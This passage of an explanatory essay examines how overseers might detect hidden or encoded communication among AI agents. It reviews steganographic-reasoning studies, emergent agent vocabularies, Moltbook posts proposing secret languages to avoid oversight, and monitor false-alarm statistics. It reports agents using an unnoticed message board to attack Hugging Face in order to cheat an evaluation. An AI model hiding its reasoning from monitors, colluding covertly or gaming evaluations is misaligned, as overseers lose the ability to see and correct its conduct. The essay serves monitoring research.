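| Delete the odd words | Accuracy falls | No change | Accuracy falls |
| Replace them with as many other odd words | Accuracy falls | No change | No change |
| Swap one for a word that seems to stand for another value | Answer changes to match | No change | No change |

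Deletion alone can't distinguish notes from filler. Any edit may also lower accuracy simply because the model isn't used to edited text, as happened when Anthropic deleted words at random. The last edit is the most informative because it should produce a particular wrong answer, but the overseer must first guess what the word stands for.

Comparing unedited reasoning with and without odd words is easier but can mislead, because a question's difficulty can affect both the model's accuracy and how often it uses odd words. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. The model gets 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones right, whatever words it uses, but odd words appear in 20% of its attempts at easy questions and 60% at hard ones. Accuracy will then be 52.5% with odd words and 73% without them. Comparing repeated attempts at the same question removes this effect.

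An odd vocabulary therefore establishes only structure. An overseer would have to show that the words vary with the problem's intermediate steps to establish dependence, and that changing the words changes the answer to establish use.

### Illegible and hidden reasoning

Even if the words are working notes, they need not be concealed. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) distinguishes three abilities. In steganographic messaging, a model hides information it already has in innocent-looking text. In encoded reasoning, it works through a problem in a notation that is illegible but not disguised as ordinary text. In steganographic reasoning, it works through a problem inside text that appears to be about something else. Odd words attract attention, so they fit encoded reasoning much better than steganographic reasoning,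 which nobody has yet observed in a production model.

The researchers tested all three abilities with puzzles that require several steps. In one, a ball starts under one of five cups, a series of moves rearranges the cups, and the model must give the ball's final position. They first measured how often each model was right without written reasoning. A model's score with written reasoning is evidence that it used that reasoning only if the score is higher than this baseline.

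Schulz and colleagues gave eight frontier models instructions and worked examples. Several models could then hide a given message accurately without a monitor flagging it as suspicious. No model solved the cup puzzle better when it hid its reasoning than when it wrote nothing, and only GPT-5.5 improved on writing nothing when it used an illegible notation without concealing it. In the hidden reasoning, the first few steps were correct and the rest were no better than chance. Schulz and colleagues infer that the models worked out the first steps internally and then recorded them, without reading back what they had written.

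The skills ranked similarly by how quickly models learned them in training. On a simpler puzzle where guessing scores 50%, a Qwen model learned encoded reasoning almost immediately and messaging within about 100 training steps, but its hidden reasoning had reached only 69% accuracy after 760 steps. When the researchers trained models on correct examples instead, hidden reasoning took 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as messaging, and some models never learned it for some tasks.

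The exception was a cover task that asked the model to try different ways of packing items, so its answer contained many arbitrary choices. With this cover, GPT-5.5 solved a hidden 24-step puzzle 92% of the time, compared with 46% without written reasoning. It was the only one of nine models to succeed from instructions and examples, but the Qwen model learned to do the same with a shorter puzzle within about 20 training steps.

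These results make hidden reasoning in ordinary prose less likely for now, and encoded reasoning a more plausible explanation for odd words, because models learn it easily. But the researchers asked for each behaviour or rewarded it directly, so they measured what models can learn, not what ordinary training produces. They also studied the models' answers with the chain of thought switched off.

Their test of whether a model relies on its notes would work for odd vocabulary too. They changed one recorded value and checked whether the error carried through to the final answer. In the cup puzzle, suppose the notes after the sixth move put the ball under cup 2, and the overseer changes this to cup 4. A model that relies on its notes will give the final position that follows from cup 4, while one that has tracked the ball internally will still give the right answer. If the edit just confused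 the model and it picked one of the four wrong cups at random, it would match the predicted error only a quarter of the time.

Whether a private notation counts as steganography depends on the definition. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) includes a forecasting question that counts text as steganography only if it reads as normal language about something else, and specifies that "reusing words in a constructed language does not count". Anwar and colleagues' definition, based on the steganographic gap, could include the same notation. People may therefore disagree about whether o3's vocabulary is steganography even if they agree about everything the model does.

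### Reasoning that is never written down

Clean text doesn't show that nothing is hidden, because a model may do the relevant reasoning without writing it down. UK AISI reported in December 2026 that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The institute measured how hard a maths problem models can solve without writing any working. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for the earlier models tested was about six minutes.

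Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, but they still have difficulty keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute did not measure how often models do this in ordinary use. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of the properties are weakening faster than they expected.

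This makes the editing tests harder to interpret. If a model can solve a problem without writing anything, deleting its odd words will leave its accuracy unchanged, whatever the words are. An overseer must therefore use problems that the model fails without written reasoning. Schulz and colleagues chose the cup puzzle because models could nearly solve the simpler puzzle without written reasoning. As models improve, such problems will have to become longer and harder.

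### A shorthand for treating an alien

Agents that talk to one another have a reason to develop shorthand, because it saves time. The research funder Schmidt Sciences supported GlossoGen, a platform for studying this under controlled conditions. The platform's leaders are Elias Stengel-Eskin and Simon Kirby, who also worked on the statistics of humpback song.

In the main task described in Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026), a Veyru, a cube-shaped alien that emits sounds and colours, falls ill on Earth. A stranger beside it can see the symptoms but knows nothing about Veyru medicine, so the stranger calls a doctor, who knows the medicine but can't see the patient. The Veyru gets worse if they take too long to communicate. The agents repeat the task, so an abbreviation they agree on once can save time in later rounds.

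In *GlossoGen*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) report that the agents developed languages that people could not understand. In these compositional languages, the meaning of a message came from the meanings of its parts. The agents could also form new words by rule, as English speakers can add "-less" to many nouns. Three conditions were essential: pressure to be efficient, sufficiently strong models, and a "postmortem" stage in which the agents could agree on conventions.

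The design gives good grounds for claiming that the messages depend on the symptoms and that the doctor uses them. Only the stranger knows the symptoms, and the doctor needs them to choose a treatment. New agents also learned the languages just from seeing them in use, which would be difficult if the words weren't consistently related to the task. But a doctor could also improve over many rounds by learning which treatments usually work. To settle this, researchers could swap in the stranger's message from another round and see whether the doctor treats the symptoms from that round.

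Secrecy is much less certain. People couldn't read the messages, but weaker models could learn a language that stronger ones had already developed. A monitoring model might therefore learn it from the same transcripts, perhaps using the record of the postmortem stage as a glossary. An overseer could measure the steganographic gap after the monitor had read ten rounds, then 50, then 200. If the gap closed, the agents would have a dialect that the monitor could learn. If it stayed wide even for a monitor as capable as the agents, the case for secrecy would be stronger.

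Compositional messages may be a new language or coded English. If agents write "bl" for blue and "hi" for a high-pitched sound, "blhi" is compositional, but it is just abbreviated English. To tell which it is, one could replace every coined form with its English meaning and ask a new reader about the patient. If the reader did as well as with ordinary English, the agents would have changed little besides the spelling. If the reader still failed, order or word endings probably carried meaning in ways that English doesn't use.

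Counting symbols would not answer either question. Shortening words removes predictable letters, which tends to raise the entropy per letter even when no one is trying to hide anything. As with undeciphered scripts, many innocent notations would have similar entropy.

### Phrases in simulated towns

Emergence, a New York company, studied agents that had no particular task to finish quickly. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) describe the company's platform and argue that most tests of agents are like exams that last minutes or hours, while real systems may run for weeks or months. In Emergence's second large experiment, published in September 2026, agents spent 16 days in simulated worlds with more than 34 locations, over 120 tools and real news.

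*AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out* (Fernández de Lis, 2026) gives the main results of an experiment with eight worlds of ten agents each. Seven worlds each ran on a single model, and the eighth ran on a mixture. In three worlds, the share of messages that the researchers couldn't understand rose steeply in the first days, approaching 55% with Gemini and 50% with GPT, and passing 40% with Claude. The share reached 20% with DeepSeek, and it stayed below 5% with Qwen and Mistral for almost the whole experiment. The Grok world collapsed on the fourth day.

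The researchers could work out some of the phrases. In the GPT world, "clean null" meant that an agent had checked for a signal and found none (863 uses). Claude agents used "name-first" to mean taking responsibility for a claim by putting one's name to it (1,065 uses). In the mixed world, a "cold read" was an independent check to settle a dispute (1,472 uses). The researchers could not work out others, such as "demurrage plus oral memory equals a valve that can't be ghosted".

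A message can baffle readers because it is compressed, metaphorical or empty, but news coverage treated the agents' language as concealment. Euronews' headline, *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026), is typical. Tony Thorne, who directs a slang archive at King's College London, read the transcripts and compared them to *Finnegans Wake*, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026). The same article quotes Emergence's co-founder Satya Nitta, who says that being able to observe agents is not the same as understanding them. His remark fairly describes the result, and it would hold even if the agents were hiding nothing.

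Baronchelli (2026), who has studied shared conventions for about 20 years, says in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* that nobody has shown that the agents invented an entirely new language or deliberately hid their conversations. Some messages relied on shared metaphors, and others used technical jargon that didn't clearly refer to anything. He also points out that Emergence ran each world only once.

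That last point limits any comparison between models. Ten agents in one world read and repeat one another's phrases, so they are no more independent than 40 calls from one elephant. The unit of analysis is the world, and there is only one per model. If you shuffle the labels "Gemini" and "Mistral" between two worlds, there are only two arrangements, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.5. An unusual phrase on the first day might have led to a difference between the worlds that would not recur if the same models were run again.

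The best-known phrase, "ledger remembers who", also shows how little a count can establish. One agent began writing it as a warning that no action would go unpunished, and others adopted it. Fernández de Lis reports nearly 5,000 uses. If all occurred in one world, each agent wrote the phrase about 31 times a day on average. A phrase repeated that often, regardless of what is happening, conveys little information each time.

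The researchers inferred the meanings of some phrases from when agents used them. For those phrases, this is some evidence of dependence, and it also counts against secrecy. There is less evidence of use. To test for it, researchers could restore a world to the moment before someone asks for a "cold read" and run it several times each with the original phrase, with "independent check", and with an equally odd phrase from another world. If agents carried out a check after the first two phrases but not the third, "cold read" would be working as shorthand. If they behaved the same way in all three cases, they would be responding to something else in the conversation.

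So far, the evidence shows only that the undeciphered phrases have structure. The missing test is to have two copies of the same outside model predict what agents do after an obscure message, with only one copy given the world's earlier messages. If only the copy with the history succeeded, the message would depend on shared context. If both failed but agents in the world still reacted to the phrase consistently, there would be a real reason to suspect a code.

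### Names that spread by copying

Language models tend to continue in the style of the text in front of them, so a phrase can spread through a group because agents copy it, even if it carries no information. Copying is therefore a natural null model for shared vocabulary. A larger study, *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (2026), which Baronchelli co-wrote, offers some evidence about this model. It followed names that agents coined in about 2.6 million messages from eight simulated towns, 40 grid worlds and a public social network.

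Agents coined many names in every setting, but few caught on. Agents more often adopted names they had been more exposed to, and adoption was most common near the agent that had coined the name. Simple copying would produce both patterns. In the towns and on the social network, agents adopted shorter names more often, which resembles Zipf's law of brevity. The memory experiments with meaningless sequences showed that this law can hold without a listener.

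Two other results are harder to explain as copying of style. Names that spread across a town within hours mostly identified tools and proposals, which agents need to refer to when they work together. In follow-up experiments, agents gave labels to objects with no distinguishing features, and separate populations settled on different labels. If the labels came only from the models' shared training, the populations would probably have agreed. The differences suggest that each population's labels depended on its own history, so an outside reader would need to know some of that history to understand them.

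When the agents in one town tried to write outside their simulation, a burst of naming followed. This was a single event, and any new project gives agents new things to name, so it doesn't show that an overseer could use such bursts as an alarm. Testing that would require a comparison with bursts of naming during harmless projects of similar size.

### Plain words on a hidden board

Agents can also coordinate in words that anyone could read. The OpenAI agents that found an unplanned channel in July 2026 developed conventions for identifying themselves, sharing files and managing shared resources. Baronchelli writes that the agents came to act on terms such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "STOP", and that some began signing messages cryptographically after others impersonated them. These are signs that the agents were using the messages to coordinate, because they changed what they did in response to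 what others wrote.

One project the agents organised was an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, which they hoped would let them cheat an evaluation. The investigators found that some agents recognised the attack as wrong and outside their task but joined because it seemed useful to the group. The investigators could reconstruct all of this despite the shorthand. The message board itself had gone unnoticed, and a detector for odd vocabulary would have been little help to an overseer who didn't know where to look.

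### Agents that propose secret languages

Some agents write about evading human readers. In *Emergent Languages in Populations of Language Model Agents*, Beltoft, Brach and colleagues (2026) searched posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They used a set of rules to find about 6,000 possible mentions of new languages, then a language model to classify them, which left 518. Of these, 166 were about saving tokens, 106 about new natural languages, and 59 about avoiding oversight.

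The second stage therefore discarded about 91% of the matches, and only about 1% of the original matches ended up in the category that would worry an overseer most. Even those 59 posts only propose a secret language, which shows that an agent can describe one, perhaps because its owner asked it to, but not that any other agent adopted it.

Beltoft and colleagues looked at some cases by hand and found surprisingly sophisticated ideas, including hiding messages in ordinary language. They also found that other language models could learn all the languages from their descriptions alone. This makes the languages practical for agents, but a monitor that finds the public description can also learn to read them. To show that a proposal had led to covert communication, researchers would need to find later posts that fit the proposed language better than ordinary posts do, and then replies that depend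 on the hidden content.

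## How many false alarms would a monitor raise?

The search for secret languages on Moltbook turned up about 100 matches for every post about avoiding oversight. A monitor that reads agents' everyday messages could do worse, because hidden messages may be much rarer among them. Suppose 10 messages in a million carry hidden content, and a test has 50% recall at a 1% false positive rate. The test catches 5 of the 10, but it also flags about 10,000 messages without hidden content, so about one alarm in 2,000 is real.

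The general formula is

P(hidden content | alarm) = bR / [bR + (1 − b)F]

where b is the base rate, R is the recall and F is the false positive rate. If half of the messages carried hidden content, as in many experiments, 98% of the same test's alarms would be real. People who judge an alarm by the test's accuracy alone, and ignore b, commit the base-rate fallacy.

When the test doesn't flag a message, the probability that it contains a hidden message falls only by about half, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 198,000, because five hidden messages remain among the roughly 990,000 unflagged ones.

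*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works through the same problem for programs that detect break-ins on computer networks. A small network might log a million records a day and suffer two intrusions, each affecting about ten records. If every ten records count as one event, two events in 100,000 are intrusions. With perfect recall and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, two thirds of the alarms would be real. Lowering recall to 70% reduces this share only to 58%, but keeping perfect recall and raising the false positive rate to 1 in 1,000 reduces it to 2%.

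Even if half of all alarms are real, that may be too few. Axelsson knew of no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, but studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most would stop trusting a device if half its alarms were false.

The false alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per message or per conversation. If a test wrongly flags 1% of innocent messages and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one message in 63% of innocent conversations that are 100 messages long.

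### The rule of three

For half of the alarms to be real in the first example, the test can flag only about 5 innocent messages in a million. To check this, an overseer could run it on n messages known to be clean. If the true false positive rate is F, the chance of no alarms at all is

(1 − F)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nF)

This chance falls to 5% when nF is about 3. So if the test raises no alarms on n clean messages, the overseer can be 95% confident that F is below 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Showing that F is below 5 in a million therefore takes 600,000 clean messages with no alarms. The limits given earlier for watermark tests are slightly higher because they allow a 2.5% chance of error, so 3.7 replaces the 3.

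To pass this check reliably, a test needs a false alarm rate well below the limit. A test that wrongly flags exactly 5 messages in a million would get through 600,000 clean messages without an alarm only 5% of the time. A test that wrongly flags 1 in a million would still fail 45% of the time. If there is one false alarm, the 3 becomes 4.7, and the overseer needs about 950,000 clean messages instead of 600,000. The clean messages must also be independent of one another and resemble the ones the monitor will read.

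### Two million images from eBay

In 2001 the press reported that terrorists were hiding messages in images on auction sites. Provos and Honeyman checked this in *Detecting Steganographic Content on the Internet* (2001) by downloading more than two million images from eBay. They tested the images for traces of three freely available programs, which hide data by changing the last binary digit of numbers that encode the image. Encrypted data contain about as many ones as zeros, so hiding them this way makes values that differ only in the last digit about equally common.

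They first tried the detector on about 1,500 photographs from one digital camera and got no false positives. By the rule of three, the false-positive rate for such photographs was probably below 0.2%. That low rate did not carry over to the more varied images on eBay, where the detector flagged about 17,000, or roughly 1%. Many of the eBay images were of much lower quality than the camera's photographs, and drawings and pictures with plain backgrounds also caused false alarms.

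To find out whether any of the alarms were real, Provos and Honeyman tried to open the hidden messages by guessing passwords from a dictionary. They spread the work over 60 computers and included test images with known passwords, which the computers found. About 15,000 of the flagged images supposedly contained messages hidden by a program called JPHide. JPHide stores a check value of at least 40 bits, so even ten billion wrong guesses would have only about a 1% chance of producing a false match. The researchers processed all 15,000 images and found no messages.

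The check was much less useful for the roughly 2,000 images that the detector attributed to another program, OutGuess. OutGuess stores very little data that can confirm a password, so trying passwords from a large dictionary produced apparent matches for every image. A follow-up test helps only if its own false positive rate is low.

Finding nothing still limited how common the messages were likely to be. The detector missed between 15% and 60% of JPHide messages in trials, and an earlier study had found that a dictionary could break nearly 25% of passwords. At worst, the search had about a 10% chance of finding any given JPHide message (40% × 25%). At that rate, if eBay had contained 30 of them, the search would have had a 96% chance of finding at least one.

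This estimate assumes that people who hide messages choose passwords as carelessly as everyone else. Provos and Honeyman thought the most likely explanation was that nobody was making significant use of steganography on the internet. But they looked at only one website and three programs, and the newest version of OutGuess could already evade their tests. A careful group with its own method and a strong password would have gone unnoticed.

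### The Bible code

Searching for many possible codes can also produce an impressive result where there is no message. The best-known case involves equidistant letter sequences, which are words formed by taking letters at regular intervals, such as "set" from every second letter of "sweet". Any long text contains a huge number of them. Witztum, Rips and Rosenberg (1994), in *Equidistant Letter Sequences in the Book of Genesis*, claimed that the names of famous rabbis appeared as such sequences in the Hebrew text, unusually close to their dates of birth or death, although the rabbis lived long after the book was written.

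After trying the idea on 34 rabbis, the researchers tested it on a new list of 32, chosen by the length of their entries in an encyclopedia. They compared the real pairs of rabbis and dates with 999,999 random rearrangements. On the best of four measures of closeness, the real pairs ranked fourth out of a million, a p-value of 0.000004. Multiplying by four to correct for the number of measures gave 0.000016. The same test found no significant effect in *War and Peace*, the Book of Isaiah or shuffled versions of Genesis.

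*Solving the Bible Code Puzzle* (McKay, Bar-Natan and colleagues, 1999) traced the result to the choice of names. Rabbis are known by many nicknames, acronyms and spellings, and the original list contained fewer than half of them. McKay and colleagues made a new list for the same 32 rabbis by keeping 83 of the names, deleting 20 and adding 29. With the new list, the rabbis' names were close to their dates in *War and Peace*, with a significance level of one in a million, and the effect in Genesis disappeared. A biblical scholar who examined both lists found no essential difference in quality.

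The random rearrangements could not reveal this problem, because someone had already chosen the names. If the chosen names lie near the right dates in Genesis, the real pairs will score better than the rearranged ones. The control texts could not reveal it either, since names that fit Genesis would fit *War and Peace* only by chance.

Sixteen yes-or-no choices can be enough to produce such a result, because they give 65,536 versions of an analysis. If the versions were independent, the best would typically have a p-value of around 1 in 65,000 by chance. In practice the versions overlap, so searching them is less effective, but dozens of names were open to choice. The result was also very sensitive to these choices, since removing four of the 32 rabbis weakened it from 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 30.

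The dates also left room for choice, because Hebrew has at least eight regular ways of writing a day and month, which can be used in 255 combinations. The original study used three of the eight, and on two of four measures this combination gave the strongest result of all 255. McKay and colleagues consider this and many similar results strong evidence that the data had been tuned to the test, but they do not say how this happened, and it need not have been deliberate.

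McKay and colleagues also asked a historian, Simcha Emanuel, to list names for the 32 rabbis without seeing the original list. The lowest of the four p-values was 0.233, and for a new set of 26 rabbis it was 0.404. In a third experiment, Emanuel followed the spelling rules of the first list, and the lowest p-value was 0.254. When McKay and colleagues then pointed out some differences in style, he revised his names openly and in good faith, and the lowest p-value fell considerably, to 0.017, or about 0.07 after correction for four measures.

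Harold Gans, then at the US National Security Agency, had reported a similar effect using the cities where the rabbis were born and died. A committee at the Hebrew University ran two new versions of his experiment, with experts whose identities were secret even from most of the committee. *Findings of the Committee to Investigate the Gans-Inbal Results* (Aumann and Furstenberg, 2004) reports that both failed to confirm the code. McKay's *The rise and fall of the Gans experiment* gives the p-values as 0.463 and 0.617, when success required a value below 0.001.

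The dispute continued in *Analyses of the "Gans" Committee Report*, by Aumann, Furstenberg and colleagues, where committee member Isaak Lapides says he refused to sign because the experts' data contained dozens of errors. McKay had tested this objection by scrambling some of Gans's original place names, and found that only an implausibly high error rate would weaken the result that much. Robert Aumann, who had once thought the case for the code was ironclad, concluded that the data involved too many judgement calls to support any meaningful scientific conclusion.

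### Searching many codes without fooling oneself

An overseer looking for hidden signals in an agent's messages has at least as much freedom. With 50 pairs of synonyms, 20 private facts and ten ways of selecting messages, the overseer could run 10,000 different tests. At a 1% false positive rate, about 100 of them would flag an innocent agent.

The simplest precaution is to fix the test in advance. Before seeing the messages, the overseer writes down which private fact, words, period and statistic the test will use. The overseer must also specify how to prepare the data, which the Bible code study left open to choice. But a test fixed in advance can find only what the overseer thought to look for.

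Alternatively, the overseer can run all 10,000 tests and multiply every p-value by 10,000. If each test statistic follows a normal curve, keeping the overall chance of a false alarm at 1% raises the threshold for each test from 2.33 standard deviations to 4.75. The strength of a real signal grows with the square root of the number of messages, so the overseer needs only about (4.75 / 2.33)², or four times, as many messages to have the same chance of catching it. But the multiplier must also count every test that the overseer tried and abandoned, and few people keep a record of those.

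A looser correction limits the share of discoveries that are false, instead of the chance of making even one false discovery. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 tests have p-values below 0.0005. Chance alone would produce about five, so roughly 10% of the 50 are probably false. That error rate is acceptable for deciding what to investigate, but not for accusing anyone.

The overseer can also search one half of the messages for candidate codes and test the best ones on the other half. Suppose a real code would score 5 standard deviations on all the messages. It would then average about 3.5 on half of them. The highest score among 10,000 candidates that are not real codes is usually above 3.5, so the overseer should test the top 20 candidates rather than only the best. The real code will be among them about three times in four. Its typical p-value in the second half is about 0.0002, or 0.004 after correction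 for 20 tests.

These held-out data must come from separate runs and can be used only once. If the overseer changes the test after seeing the result and tries again on the same data, those data have become part of the search. Similarly, the fresh list of rabbis failed as held-out data because the choice of their names was still open.

### Looking again every day

A monitor that applies a test with a 1% false positive rate to each day's messages has a 97% chance of flagging an innocent agent at least once in a year. The risk also grows with repeated checks if each one retests all the messages accumulated so far. With ten evenly spaced checks and a 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%, and it approaches 100% as the number of checks increases without limit.

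A sequential test allows for this. The overseer can think of it as a series of bets against the agent's innocence. The stake starts at 1, and after each message the overseer multiplies it by

P(message | agent is signalling) / P(message | agent is innocent)

Suppose the wholesaler's agent normally writes "large" 80% of the time and "big" the rest, but writes each half the time when it is signalling. Each "large" multiplies the stake by 0.5 / 0.8, or 0.625, and each "big" multiplies it by 0.5 / 0.2, or 2.5. If the agent is innocent, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1, so the game is fair. A fair game that starts at 1 has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, since otherwise a player who stopped there would make a profit on average. The overseer can therefore check the stake after every message and raise an alarm if it reaches 100, with at most a 1% chance of a false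 alarm. If the agent is signalling, the stake takes a little over 20 messages on average to reach 100.

The guarantee depends on knowing how an innocent agent writes. If a model update lowers an innocent agent's use of "large" to 70%, the game is no longer fair, and the chance that the stake eventually reaches 100 rises from at most 1% to between 24% and 31%.

### Thresholds from clean messages

When nobody knows the distribution of innocent scores, the overseer can set the threshold from the scores of clean messages, as with the collusion probes. A false positive rate of 5 in a million requires at least 199,999 clean messages, with the threshold at the highest score among them.

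That is a third of the 600,000 messages the rule of three requires, because the guarantee is weaker. The false alarm rate is 5 in a million on average over the clean samples the overseer might have drawn. For any one sample, the true rate has a 37% chance of being higher than that, and a 5% chance of being higher than 15 in a million.

Clean messages are also hard to get. An overseer might use a million messages from the working system and assume that nearly all are innocent. If ten of them carry hidden content and have the ten highest scores, a threshold set to flag 5 in a million will miss half of them, because the hidden messages themselves pushed it up. A sample from another source avoids this problem but may differ from the system's messages in innocent ways, as the camera photographs differed from the eBay images.

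### Following up an alarm

A second test can be slow and expensive because it only examines the flagged messages. In the first example, the first test flags 5 hidden messages and 10,000 innocent ones. Suppose the second test also has 50% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and its mistakes are independent of the first test's. About 2.5 hidden messages and 100 innocent ones remain. A third such test leaves about 1.25 hidden messages and one innocent one. More than half of the final alarms are then real, but the three tests together catch only one hidden message in eight.

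A much stronger second test would be better. With 90% recall and a 0.05% false positive rate, it would leave 4.5 real messages and 5 innocent ones. Rerunning the agent with the private fact changed might come close to this accuracy if the overseer has a good guess at the fact.

The two tests need to be independent. If both give high scores to stock lists, the second may confirm half of the first one's false alarms, leaving 5,000. The password check worked well for JPHide because poor image quality, which caused errors in the detector, doesn't affect whether a password fits.

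The right threshold also depends on what happens after an alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every alarm is costly, while ignoring alarms makes a detection system useless. It proposes rules for how long to wait before responding.

A false alarm matters less when the response to it is automatic. Dimgba and Williams tried rewriting texts to destroy any message hidden in the choice of synonyms. Rewriting every text prevented a receiver from fully recovering 103 of the 104 messages. Rewriting only the texts flagged at the strict setting stopped just one message, because the detector missed the rest. The looser setting gave more protection but altered about a third of the innocent texts.

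### Pooling messages from one agent

Counting alarms per agent can help a great deal if one agent sends many hidden messages. Suppose the million messages come from 10,000 agents that send 100 each, and one agent sends all ten hidden messages. The first test flags an average of one message from each innocent agent and about six from the guilty one. If the overseer investigates only agents with at least seven flagged messages, it has a 36% chance of investigating the guilty agent and also investigates an average of 0.7 innocent agents. About one in three investigations would then be justified, compared with one in 2,000 if the overseer investigated every flagged message. Counting alarms per agent would barely help if ten different agents had sent one hidden message each.

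This calculation assumes that the test's mistakes are spread evenly over the innocent agents. Suppose instead that 1% of the agents write mostly stock lists, and the test wrongly flags half of their messages. It flags only about 0.5% of the other agents' messages, so the overall false positive rate is still 1%. But now 100 innocent agents have about 50 flagged messages each. All of them exceed the limit of seven and look much more suspicious than the guilty agent with six.

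The same problem limits tests that average an agent's scores. If the scores of any two messages from one innocent agent have a correlation of 0.1, then 100 messages provide only as much information as about nine independent ones, and no number of messages provides more than ten would. Repeated word pairs inflate the evidence for a watermark in the same way. A shared prompt can also inflate evidence of collusion, as with the agents that refused to collude but still set off the probes.

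The overseer therefore has to measure the false positive rate for whole agents. By the rule of three, the overseer must test 30,000 clean agents without an alarm to show that a pooled test wrongly flags fewer than 1 agent in 10,000. Six clean agents that send 100,000 messages each would supply the 600,000 clean messages that the test for single messages required, but six agents are too few to measure the rate for agents.
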